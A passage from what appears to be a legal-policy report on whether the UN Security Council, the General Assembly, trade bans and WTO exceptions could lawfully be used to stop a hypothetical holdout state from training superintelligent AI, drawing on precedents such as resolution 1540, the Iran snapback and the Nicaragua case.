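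A narrower objection would matter more for an AI ban. Articles 11 and 26 of the Charter let the Assembly and the Council make only recommendations or plans for the general regulation of armaments. Some lawyers infer that the Council may disarm one dangerous state but may not set arms limits for all. State H would have trouble using this argument, because its government says the cluster is civilian, and chatbots are not armaments. If it instead called the cluster a matter of national defence, it would make the threat to the peace easier to establish.

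The Charter's text better supports those who say the Council can legislate. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", and the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. Governments' later conduct also supports this view, at least on terrorism. In 2014 the Council unanimously required all states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and this time governments welcomed the new law. Musmeci treats that reaction as subsequent practice, which under the Vienna Convention can help to establish what a treaty means. But he concludes that states are less willing to accept general laws on other subjects. Wang finds that the Council has largely stopped legislating in the past decade because its members learned from the reaction to resolution 1540.

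Tsagourias (2011), in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, doubts that legal argument can restrain the Council, because the Charter has no enforceable criteria for when it may legislate and no compulsory court to apply them. He instead proposes a principle of subsidiarity, under which the level of authority best able to achieve peace and security should make the rules, and the Council should interfere with national authority only where necessary. Applied to AI, this principle would favour a treaty for as long as one could work, and Council action once a single holdout could defeat the treaty. Even then, the Council should set the limit and let each government choose how to enforce it at home.

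These arguments all challenge the idea that State H consented when it joined the UN. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that a state can normally avoid a new rule by refusing to sign a treaty or by objecting while a custom forms. Legislation under Chapter VII removes both options. It also sets aside states' legal equality in making rules, since fifteen governments decide for the rest. State H's letter of objection, though useful against a customary ban, would have no effect here.

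### Could a court overturn the order?

No court has general authority to review the Council's decisions. IILJ's *UNSC and the Rule of Law* (2017) describes the Council as a creature of law whose decisions are subject to no formal review, so the real checks on it are political. In its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the ICJ disclaimed any power of judicial review, but it considered the objections to the Council's resolutions anyway and found the resolutions valid. In a 1962 opinion, it had said that each UN organ must at first determine its own jurisdiction, and that action suited to the UN's purposes is presumptively lawful.

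The Lockerbie case might have settled the matter. The judges' earlier ruling was only preliminary, and in 1998 they allowed the case to go ahead despite the Council's resolutions. But Libya, Britain and the United States ended the case by agreement in 2003, before the judges decided whether the resolutions were valid.

Criminal defendants have had a little more success in getting judges to consider the question. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, a Bosnian Serb argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal that was trying him. The appeal judges considered the argument and held that the Charter limits the Council, but that Article 41 allowed it to set up a court. Two years later, trial judges at the tribunal for Rwanda held that a court cannot judge whether a threat to the peace exists. In State H's case, a court might ask whether the Council had followed the Charter's procedures,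 but it would be very unlikely to substitute its own estimate of the danger from AI for the Council's.

Companies might have more success in court than governments. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because he had no fair chance to answer the accusations. The court reviewed only the EU regulation, not the Council's resolution. If the Council listed a chip company for supplying State H, the company could bring a similar claim in Europe. Winning would protect the company's assets there, but State H would still have a duty to stop.

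The Council could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on its own powers, but it rarely asks for one. *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* explains that members with the votes for a resolution gain nothing by inviting judges to question it. The General Assembly might ask instead if enough of its members thought the Council had gone too far.

State H could still refuse to comply, arguing that Article 25 obliges states to obey only lawful decisions and that this one is unlawful. Many lawyers reject that reading because it would let each state judge its own case, and Ahlström describes the law on this point as unsettled. A collective refusal is harder to dismiss than one state's, which would probably look like simple defiance. In June 1998, African leaders announced that they would stop observing the flight ban on Libya unless the United States and Britain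 accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed to such a trial that August, and the Council endorsed the plan.

### What the Council could order State H to do

An order addressed to State H might have four parts:

- The Council determines that State H's attempt to develop superintelligence threatens international peace and security.
- It decides that State H must suspend all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and admit inspectors.
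- It decides that every other state must withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from State H.
- It sets a date to review the evidence and says what State H would have to show before the measures end.

State H's objection that it had broken no rule and attacked nobody would be no defence under Article 39. Its stronger complaint would be that the Council had singled it out even though American and Chinese companies had been racing towards the same goal until recently. If the United States and China had really stopped, the Council could answer that State H was now the only one creating the danger. If they had kept a licensed programme of their own, the complaint would be hard to answer politically, although the order would still be legally binding.

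The Council could also start with Article 40, as it did with Iran. It could demand that State H pause for six months while an independent panel examined the cluster. This would not require the Council to decide which side's scientists were right, and it would leave State H's legal claims intact. If State H refused, the case for an order under Article 41 would be stronger.

A general law would apply to future holdouts as well as State H. The obvious model is resolution 1540, but a close copy would oblige State H to stop only unauthorised developers on its territory, so its own project could continue. The resolution covers non-state actors, which it defines as people or organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state. That definition excludes a government cluster and any private company the government has licensed.

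To apply to State H, the law would have to forbid governments themselves from developing superintelligence. The Council has never imposed such a ban on all states, even for nuclear weapons, which the permanent members possess. In 2004, nearly every government already opposed giving such weapons to terrorists, but a ban on superintelligence would lack that broad agreement. Many governments now promote AI as a route to growth and would see limits on computing as a restriction on their own future.

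*Legislator of Last Resort*, a paper on the Council's role in weapons crises, concludes that the Council's legitimacy is more secure when it enforces than when it legislates. The paper still makes a case for legislating against proliferation, because the subject is narrow and closely tied to peace, and because general rules treat states as formally equal. A ban on superintelligence limited to the largest training runs could meet the same conditions, but a resolution regulating AI research in general could not.

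The order to State H is therefore easier to defend. It follows an established practice, it avoids the dispute over legislation, and the Council can end it when the danger has passed. The coalition could add a general law for private developers modelled on resolution 1540. The Council has already combined general and targeted measures, with one resolution against smugglers everywhere and others against North Korea and Iran by name. If the Council wanted a law binding governments as well, it could try to meet the objections raised in 2004 by holding an open debate first, limiting the law to an urgent and specific danger, and setting an end date by which a treaty should replace it.

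## What does the veto leave of the Security Council route?

The Security Council could lawfully order State H to stop, but China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto the order. Whether it passes therefore depends on State H's relations with those five governments and on what they want from AI.

### The voting rule

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has long treated a permanent member's vote against a decision as a veto, but not an abstention, although the text read literally requires all five to vote in favour. The ICJ accepted that practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

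The other ten members are elected for two-year terms and have no veto. If all five permanent members support an order, the coalition needs four of the ten, and each permanent member that abstains raises that number by one. Any seven members can defeat a draft by abstaining, because that leaves only eight of the nine votes required. Africa has three of the elected seats, Asia and the Pacific two, and Latin America and the Caribbean two, so those seven governments could block an order that every permanent member wanted. They might have a motive, because developing countries repeatedly said in the Council's September 2025 debate on AI that they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

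Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. These fall mainly under Chapter VI of the Charter, where the Council can do little more than recommend. The duty does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, which the coalition would need for a binding order, so a permanent member may vote there on measures against itself. Governments rarely insist on the duty even where it might apply. In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that declared the referendum in Crimea invalid, although the draft did not invoke Chapter VII and Russia was plainly involved in the dispute.

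### Three versions of State H

Suppose first that State H is a permanent member. It would vote against the order, and the order would fail even if the other fourteen members supported it. The Council might still discuss the cluster, because Article 27(2) lets any nine members decide procedural matters without a veto.

If State H is instead an ally of a permanent member, that member's veto can protect it just as completely. In September 2025 fourteen members voted for a draft demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, but the United States, Israel's ally, vetoed it. But a permanent member does not always veto measures against an ally. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, yet it voted for sanctions on North Korea in October 2006 after the other members agreed to limit them to measures short of force. The coalition could offer State H's ally a similar bargain, such as a temporary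 pause instead of a permanent ban. If the ally abstained and the other four permanent members voted in favour, the coalition would need the votes of five elected members.

A State H with no such ally would be easier to reach, but any of the five permanent members could still block the order for reasons of its own. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN's peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, although thirteen members voted for it and Russia abstained. China said the mission had done its work, but most other governments suspected the real reason was Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan a few weeks earlier. A permanent member might veto an AI order because its companies sell chips to State H, or because it does not want a precedent that rivals could later use against its allies.

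### What the five governments want from AI

On 23 September 2026 France, as Council president, convened a meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The heads of three AI companies also spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, better verification, a system for reporting serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). These measures would leave the companies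 free to keep building more capable systems.

The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, answered that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, not only the kind that a prohibition would cover. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that American documents should call it "superintelligence" instead, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios also said that rapid progress in AI was "not a reason to pause its further development", A News reported.

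This was settled policy. Kratsios had told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In February 2026 he repeated the point while promoting exports of American AI, and praised Trump for repealing export limits that had put countries such as India in a second tier (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). A friendly State H might be one of the customers the export policy is meant to win.

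Kratsios did not say how the United States would vote on an order against one hostile country. The United States could oppose global rules and still support sanctions on an adversary, as it has with Iran and North Korea. But an American vote to stop State H from doing what American companies were doing would look like an attempt to protect those companies' lead, and China or Russia could veto the order on that ground.

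France and Britain were much more favourable to international rules. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibilities. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, according to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for rigorous testing and for governments to see what AI companies are doing. He is also working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither minister appears to have proposed a ban, and a government that wants safer AI may still vote against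 one.

China supports global governance of AI but objects to the tools the coalition would use. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also condemned "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* interprets this as a reference to the United States. An order to withhold chips from State H would closely resemble the American export controls China opposes. China might accept a limit on dangerous training runs more readily than an embargo on hardware.

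Russia doubts that the Council should deal with AI at all. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to impose rules that preserve their advantage, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He wanted specialised bodies to handle AI instead, with a new UN mechanism on information security covering AI-assisted cyberattacks and the expert talks in Geneva covering military uses. He accepted that humans must control AI but said that each state decides how to ensure this in practice. Russia had already warned against rules led by the West in December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. At the Council's first AI debate, in July 2023, Russia thought that specialists should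 discuss the subject before the Council did, according to Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*, a machine-generated summary.

Other governments have worded their statements to avoid this disagreement. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI as Council members. They recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on governing AI. The Stimson Center attributes that caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

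The day after the September meeting, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal. The deal gives the two governments somewhere to discuss a prohibition, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds.

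The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on technology and conflict that Latvia called. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the Council had a special duty to stop technological competition from destabilising peace, and asked governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI. He also wanted direct communication channels between countries to prevent misunderstandings and escalation, Yeni Şafak reports.

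Neither China nor Russia moved towards a prohibition in that debate. According to Sada El-Balad's *الصين*, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, but he defended every country's right to use it peacefully and warned against technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security. State H could quote him in its defence. TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes* reports that the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the existing foundations of international security, including the UN Charter, were as relevant as ever. His statement is compatible with using the Council's existing powers, but it does not suggest that Russia wants to use them on AI.

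### If Washington and Beijing led

The vote count would change greatly if the United States and China led the prohibition, as they do in MIRI's plan. The two governments with the most to lose from a ban would then vote for it, and many of State H's possible protectors would be reluctant to oppose both. Britain and France already favour international rules. If they joined and Russia abstained, the coalition would need votes from five of the ten elected members.

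Russia could still veto the order, so the coalition would have to find out what Russia would want in return for abstaining. Repkin asked for fair access to AI for every state, so Russia might want guaranteed use of monitored chips. Russia is also well behind the two leaders and would give up less than they would. But it might see a rival's prohibition as a chance to catch up, or shelter State H in return for access to its cluster.

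Britain and France would also have some bargaining power. They could veto Council enforcement of MIRI's main draft, whose rules they would have no power to change. The related draft, which gives seats to all five permanent members, would be easier to get through the Council.

In an older example of such cooperation, all five permanent members repeatedly voted for sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, often after American and Chinese diplomats had settled the text. But by May 2022 relations had deteriorated, and China and Russia vetoed a further round that the other thirteen members supported. A coalition that started with the United States and China in agreement would be wise to obtain its resolution early, while they still agree.

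Even then, the Council could restrain State H much more easily than it could restrain the coalition's leaders. If the United States resumed the prohibited work, it could veto any sanctions on itself. State H would have good reason to complain, and elected members might hesitate to vote for an order that its two main sponsors could break with so little risk.

### Three drafts that Russia vetoed

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution on climate change and security, with 113 states as co-sponsors. Twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against, and Russia vetoed it. The draft mainly concerned how the UN should account for climate risks when it tries to prevent conflict, and it would have required a report from the secretary-general. It contained no sanctions or limits on emissions. Russia and India argued that climate change belonged in the specialised UN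 negotiations, where every country takes part. Repkin makes nearly the same argument about AI. If Russia vetoed a request for a report on those grounds, it could easily veto an order to shut down a data centre on the same grounds.

A draft resolution on weapons in space is a closer parallel to an AI prohibition, because it dealt with a dangerous technology before anyone had deployed it. The United States believed that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device, which Russia denied. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed the draft, which affirmed the duty, already in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It also called on states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

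Russia said that the draft was too narrow, and in May it offered its own draft against placing any weapons in space. Seven members voted for it, seven voted against, and Switzerland abstained. The draft failed without a veto because it was two votes short of the nine it needed. The same could happen with AI if one group of governments proposed to stop State H and another insisted on limits for every state.

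The third veto weakened sanctions that were already in force. In 2009 the Council had created a panel of experts to investigate violations of the sanctions on North Korea, but it had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. It had been investigating reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia. The sanctions remained binding, but the Council had lost its main independent source on who was breaking them. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team without UN authority.

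An AI order should therefore give inspectors a mandate with no expiry date. If State H's protector agreed to inspections and then changed its mind, it would need a new resolution to end them, and any other permanent member could veto that. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. At the time, the United States and Britain could keep sanctions on Iraq in place against the wishes of other members because the Council had set no end date. The order could safely set a date for reviewing the evidence on State H's cluster, provided that the measures continued if the members could not agree.

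### Taking the dispute to the General Assembly

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it take up an apparent threat to the peace and recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Council from acting. If the Assembly is not in session, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session. The Council's decision to call one is procedural, so no member can veto it. Russia voted against calling an emergency session on Ukraine in February 2022, but the session went ahead.

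A General Assembly recommendation on peace and security needs the support of two thirds of the members who vote for or against it. If all 193 members did so, the coalition would need 129 votes. That is a high threshold, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, 141 members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw, and five voted against.

The coalition could ask the Assembly to recommend that every government withhold AI chips from State H. In May 1951 the Assembly voted 47 to 0 to recommend a similar embargo on arms, petroleum and other strategic goods against China and North Korea. But neither State H nor its suppliers would have a duty to obey such a recommendation. Unlike a binding order, it would also not override a supplier's promise of open trade with State H.

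The Assembly's attempt to isolate South Africa shows how much a boycott depends on suppliers. In 1962 it asked governments to boycott South African goods and stop selling the country arms. Several of South Africa's main trading partners had voted against the resolution and continued to trade. The Council did not impose a compulsory arms embargo until 1977. An AI coalition would be better placed if it included the few governments whose companies make advanced chips and chip-making equipment, since their cooperation would matter more than a larger majority in the Assembly.

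The Assembly also holds a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in April 2022 as resolution 76/262. The Assembly's president must call the debate within ten working days, unless an emergency session on the same situation is already under way. The debate cannot reverse the veto, but it obliges the vetoing government to hear other countries' objections, and it would give the coalition a chance to propose a recommendation while attention was high. After Russia vetoed the North Korea panel, the Assembly debated the veto, but the panel still closed.

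### Is there a duty not to veto?

Some lawyers argue that certain vetoes are illegal. In a 2020 book, the scholar Jennifer Trahan made this argument about vetoes of measures against genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. She reasons that the veto comes from the Charter, which ranks below peremptory norms, and that Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes. A veto could also breach a permanent member's own treaty obligations, such as the duty to prevent genocide.

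The argument is weaker for AI because no peremptory norm forbids superintelligence and State H does not intend to commit an atrocity. The coalition could say that a government breaches its duty to protect life if it blocks measures against a serious risk of extinction. But a permanent member that doubted the risk would deny that the duty applied.

The Charter's text and history also count against a general limit on the veto. Article 27(3) contains one duty to abstain, which suggests its drafters intended no others. At the founding conference in 1945, the great powers said that nobody should assume they would use the veto "wilfully to obstruct" the Council. But they refused to weaken it, and the conference rejected an Australian proposal to remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. More than 120 states, including Britain and France, have since signed a code of conduct promising not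 to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end mass atrocities. The code is voluntary, and China, Russia and the United States have not signed it.

Even if the General Assembly asked the ICJ about the veto and the judges found some vetoes unlawful, the coalition would not have its order, because the Council would still have adopted nothing. The opinion could embarrass State H's protector and make another veto politically harder, but State H would be free to continue in the meantime.

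### Making the veto protect the sanctions

In July 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231, which contained a "snapback" clause that made the veto work in favour of sanctions. Iran had agreed with six other countries to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council included the clause because Western governments wanted to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated and knew that Russia or China might veto new ones.

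Any country still in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief from them. A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to prevent it.

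The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected that reading, and the sanctions did not return in practice. In February 2021 a new American administration withdrew the claim.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, so they had a better case when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Iran had by then enriched far more uranium and to a much higher level than the deal allowed. On 19 September only four members voted to continue sanctions relief, while nine voted against and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. Under resolution 2231, the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

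Iran, Russia and China do not accept that result. They argue that the three European governments broke their own promises under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans reply that they started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were plain. On 18 October 2025, the day resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that the resolution and all its restrictions had ended. The European Union had by then restored its own sanctions. At a Security Council meeting that December, Russia and China maintained that the revived UN sanctions had no legal basis.

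The Europeans have the stronger reading of the clause, because the return of sanctions depended only on whether a participant had given notice and whether the Council had then voted to continue the relief. But while the veto could restore the sanctions' legal force, it could not make China stop buying Iranian oil. A chip embargo on State H would have the same weakness if a major supplier considered it void.

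A snapback for State H would also need a first resolution that no permanent member vetoed. The best opportunity might come if State H agreed to pause its cluster in return for access to monitored chips. The Council could then adopt an embargo, suspend it while State H complied, and provide for its automatic return. After the Iranian dispute, Russia and China may be less willing to accept such terms, so the clause would have to specify who could trigger it, on what evidence, and whether they had to try anything else first. It would also have to work much faster than the thirty days the Council allowed for Iran, because in that time State H's finished cluster could complete about twenty-five training runs at the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit.

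## Are trade bans and secondary sanctions against a holdout lawful?

A veto can stop the Security Council from ordering an embargo, but it does not oblige anyone to trade with State H. The coalition's members could refuse to sell it chips and could penalise foreign companies that did. A government has wide freedom to restrict its own exports, but its right to control what other countries' companies sell is much more disputed.

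### Refusing to sell

A refusal to trade is usually retorsion, so it needs no legal excuse. Visa bans, which Scher and colleagues also suggest, are normally retorsion too, because states have no general duty to admit foreigners.

The Reagan administration armed rebels and used economic pressure to try to change the policies of Nicaragua's left-wing government. It ended economic aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983, and banned all trade with the country on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these economic measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to intervention in the country's affairs. The International Court of Justice (1986) disagreed, holding that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or some other specific duty requires it to.

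A coalition member could therefore stop selling chips to State H simply because it disliked the cluster, unless it had promised to trade. The United States had made such a promise to Nicaragua in a 1956 friendship and commerce treaty, and the International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the 1985 embargo breached it, according to the summary in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*. The judges did not think the sugar cut went far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and they regarded aid as largely voluntary. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests, but the judges saw no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which Washington had been criticising for four years, had become such a threat by May 1985. On the day it imposed the embargo, the United States gave notice to end the treaty, but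 the notice took a year to take effect.

A coalition government with a similar agreement should give notice before it cuts off trade with State H, and avoid selling chips to State H for years while calling that state a mortal danger.

### The GATT and its security exception

States now make most of their trade promises through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. If State H is a member, it can rely on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another by quotas, licences or other measures, apart from duties and taxes. Article I requires them to give each member the best treatment they give any country. A presumption of denial for chip exports to State H would conflict with both articles.

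Quiet government pressure on chip makers can also count as an export restriction. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that its companies would stop selling semiconductors abroad below cost. Japanese officials monitored prices and pressed the companies to comply, without formally banning the sales. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that this system was an export restriction under Article XI.

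The coalition would look first to Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate clause protects action under the UN Charter, so it would cover an embargo ordered by the Security Council. If State H's army used the cluster, the clause on military supplies might apply. But State H says the cluster is for medicine and chatbots, so the coalition would probably need to show an emergency.

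Governments argued for seventy years about who decides whether these conditions exist. A WTO panel first had the chance to rule on the question when Ukraine brought a complaint against Russia. From 2016, Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the shared border and made them go through Belarus instead. Russia claimed that it alone could judge what its security required. The United States, a third party in the case, called the exception "self-judging". It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that there were no legal criteria for reviewing a government's view of its own security.

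The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) rejected both positions. The panellists reasoned that the three circumstances limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if each government decided for itself whether they existed. The drafting history supported this reasoning. In July 1947 the War Department's representative on the American delegation proposed letting every country interpret the exception for itself. His colleagues voted the idea down because they feared that other countries would abuse it.

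The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels are not enough. Once an emergency exists, a government may define its own essential interests in good faith, and its measures need only be a plausible way to protect them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more fully the government must explain those interests. Russia explained very little, but the fighting in eastern Ukraine made its border concerns obvious, and the panel found in its favour. The law journal note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* points out that this was an unusual result for a WTO dispute.

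Under this test the coalition could easily show that essential interests are at stake and that its measures protect them. The panel counted protecting the population from external threats among a state's essential interests, and withholding chips is a direct way to slow an AI project. The emergency is harder to prove, because State H has threatened nobody. In December 2022 a panel on American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong held that an emergency requires a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. Other panels that month refused to treat a world surplus of steel as an emergency that could justify American tariffs.

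If the coalition had withdrawn its ambassadors and was openly considering an attack on the cluster, relations would probably be bad enough to count as an emergency. State H would object that the coalition had created the crisis, but the WTO panel in Russia's case held that who caused an emergency is irrelevant to whether one exists. That helps the coalition, although it also rewards governments for making threats.

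### A health exception without an emergency

Article XX of the GATT may suit the coalition better, because it allows measures necessary to protect human life or health and does not require an emergency. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French asbestos ban that Canada had challenged, and ruled that a government may in good faith rely on a respected minority of scientists. The coalition would therefore not have to prove that most experts expected a catastrophe.

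Article XX forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The United States lost a case on this ground in 1998 over its ban on shrimp from countries that did not require turtle-safe nets. The Appellate Body objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others, and had demanded almost exactly its own methods. It upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States had offered talks to the complaining countries and agreed to accept methods as effective as its own. A chip ban would be easier to defend if the coalition had offered State H talks and was willing to sell it chips if it adopted equally effective safeguards. The ban would be very hard to defend if the United States and China kept comparable clusters running under a licence that State H could never obtain.

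### China's complaint about American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China requested WTO consultations on 12 December. Its commerce ministry complained that the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022).

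The United States replied that WTO rules do not allow review of national security questions. It repeated this position in a letter, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), about whether Taiwan could join the talks. The dispute did not move past consultations for years, and USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending, so China has no ruling on whether such controls are lawful.

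A favorable ruling might not have helped China much. A losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. Such an appeal leaves the panel's ruling without legal force. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* predicted that the United States could use an appeal to escape a ruling, and in January 2023 the United States did appeal the steel and Hong Kong rulings.

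State H would have better prospects against some other suppliers. The European Union, Japan, China and several dozen other members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves while the Appellate Body is closed. If State H joined that arrangement, it could obtain a final ruling against the Netherlands or Japan, which make essential chip equipment, though not against the United States. Even then, WTO remedies don't compensate for past losses. A supplier that kept its ban would face retaliation worth roughly the trade State H was losing, and a frightened government might accept that.

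### Treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can put pressure on countries that haven't joined without legally binding them. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and many of its customers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992, and every UN member has now joined.

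The protocol also allows parties to trade with a non-party if their meeting decides, from data the non-party has supplied, that it fully complies with the limits. An AI treaty could copy this concession. The restriction depends on what a country does, so a government that objects to joining can still avoid it. MIRI's draft starts from a presumption against any non-party. If it instead had parties supply any country that kept within the limits and admitted inspectors, it would fit Article XX better and give State H a reason to comply without signing.

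The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties more tightly for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve agents, only to other parties. Since 2000 the same rule has covered a second group, which includes ingredients for weapons but also has commercial uses. Non-parties can still buy chemicals that industry uses in bulk if they certify a peaceful purpose and promise not to pass them on. The restrictions put pressure even on the United States. In 1997 its chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country did not join, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force.

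*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the convention's inspection agency has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside despite trade restrictions. Governments may be more willing to give up spray-can propellants for the sake of exports than to give up something they connect with national survival. State H says it wants economic gains, so it may be closer to the countries that joined the Montreal Protocol. It also has fewer alternative suppliers, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

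Both treaties regulate the conduct of their parties, so they are consistent with the rule that a treaty cannot bind outsiders. But they do not cancel an outsider's existing rights. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when one state has joined two treaties and another has joined only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations. A coalition member that owed State H open trade under the GATT could not rely on the AI treaty to excuse its embargo. No government has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade ban at the WTO, so nobody knows exactly how a panel would treat such a ban.

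Exporting states could coordinate their controls informally, without a new treaty. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. China is not a member. An AI coalition would need its own list and a way to update it that no single exporter could block.

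### Countermeasures against a state that has broken no promise

If an embargo violates a promise to State H and no exception in the agreement covers it, the coalition could try to justify it as a countermeasure. The coalition could make the same argument for suspending other obligations, such as landing rights for State H's airlines.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the conditions for countermeasures. The target must have committed an internationally wrongful act. Before acting, the injured state must normally announce the countermeasure, offer to negotiate and demand that the target stop, although it may act at once to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must end once the target complies.

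Even a real breach justifies only a proportionate response. In 1989 Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded in 1992 by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own side. In 1997 the ICJ held that Hungary had broken their treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate.

The coalition's difficulty comes earlier, because State H cannot breach a treaty it never joined. If the coalition broke its own promises in response to the cluster, it would be the wrongdoer. A sincere belief that State H was acting unlawfully would not excuse it, because a state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong about the law.

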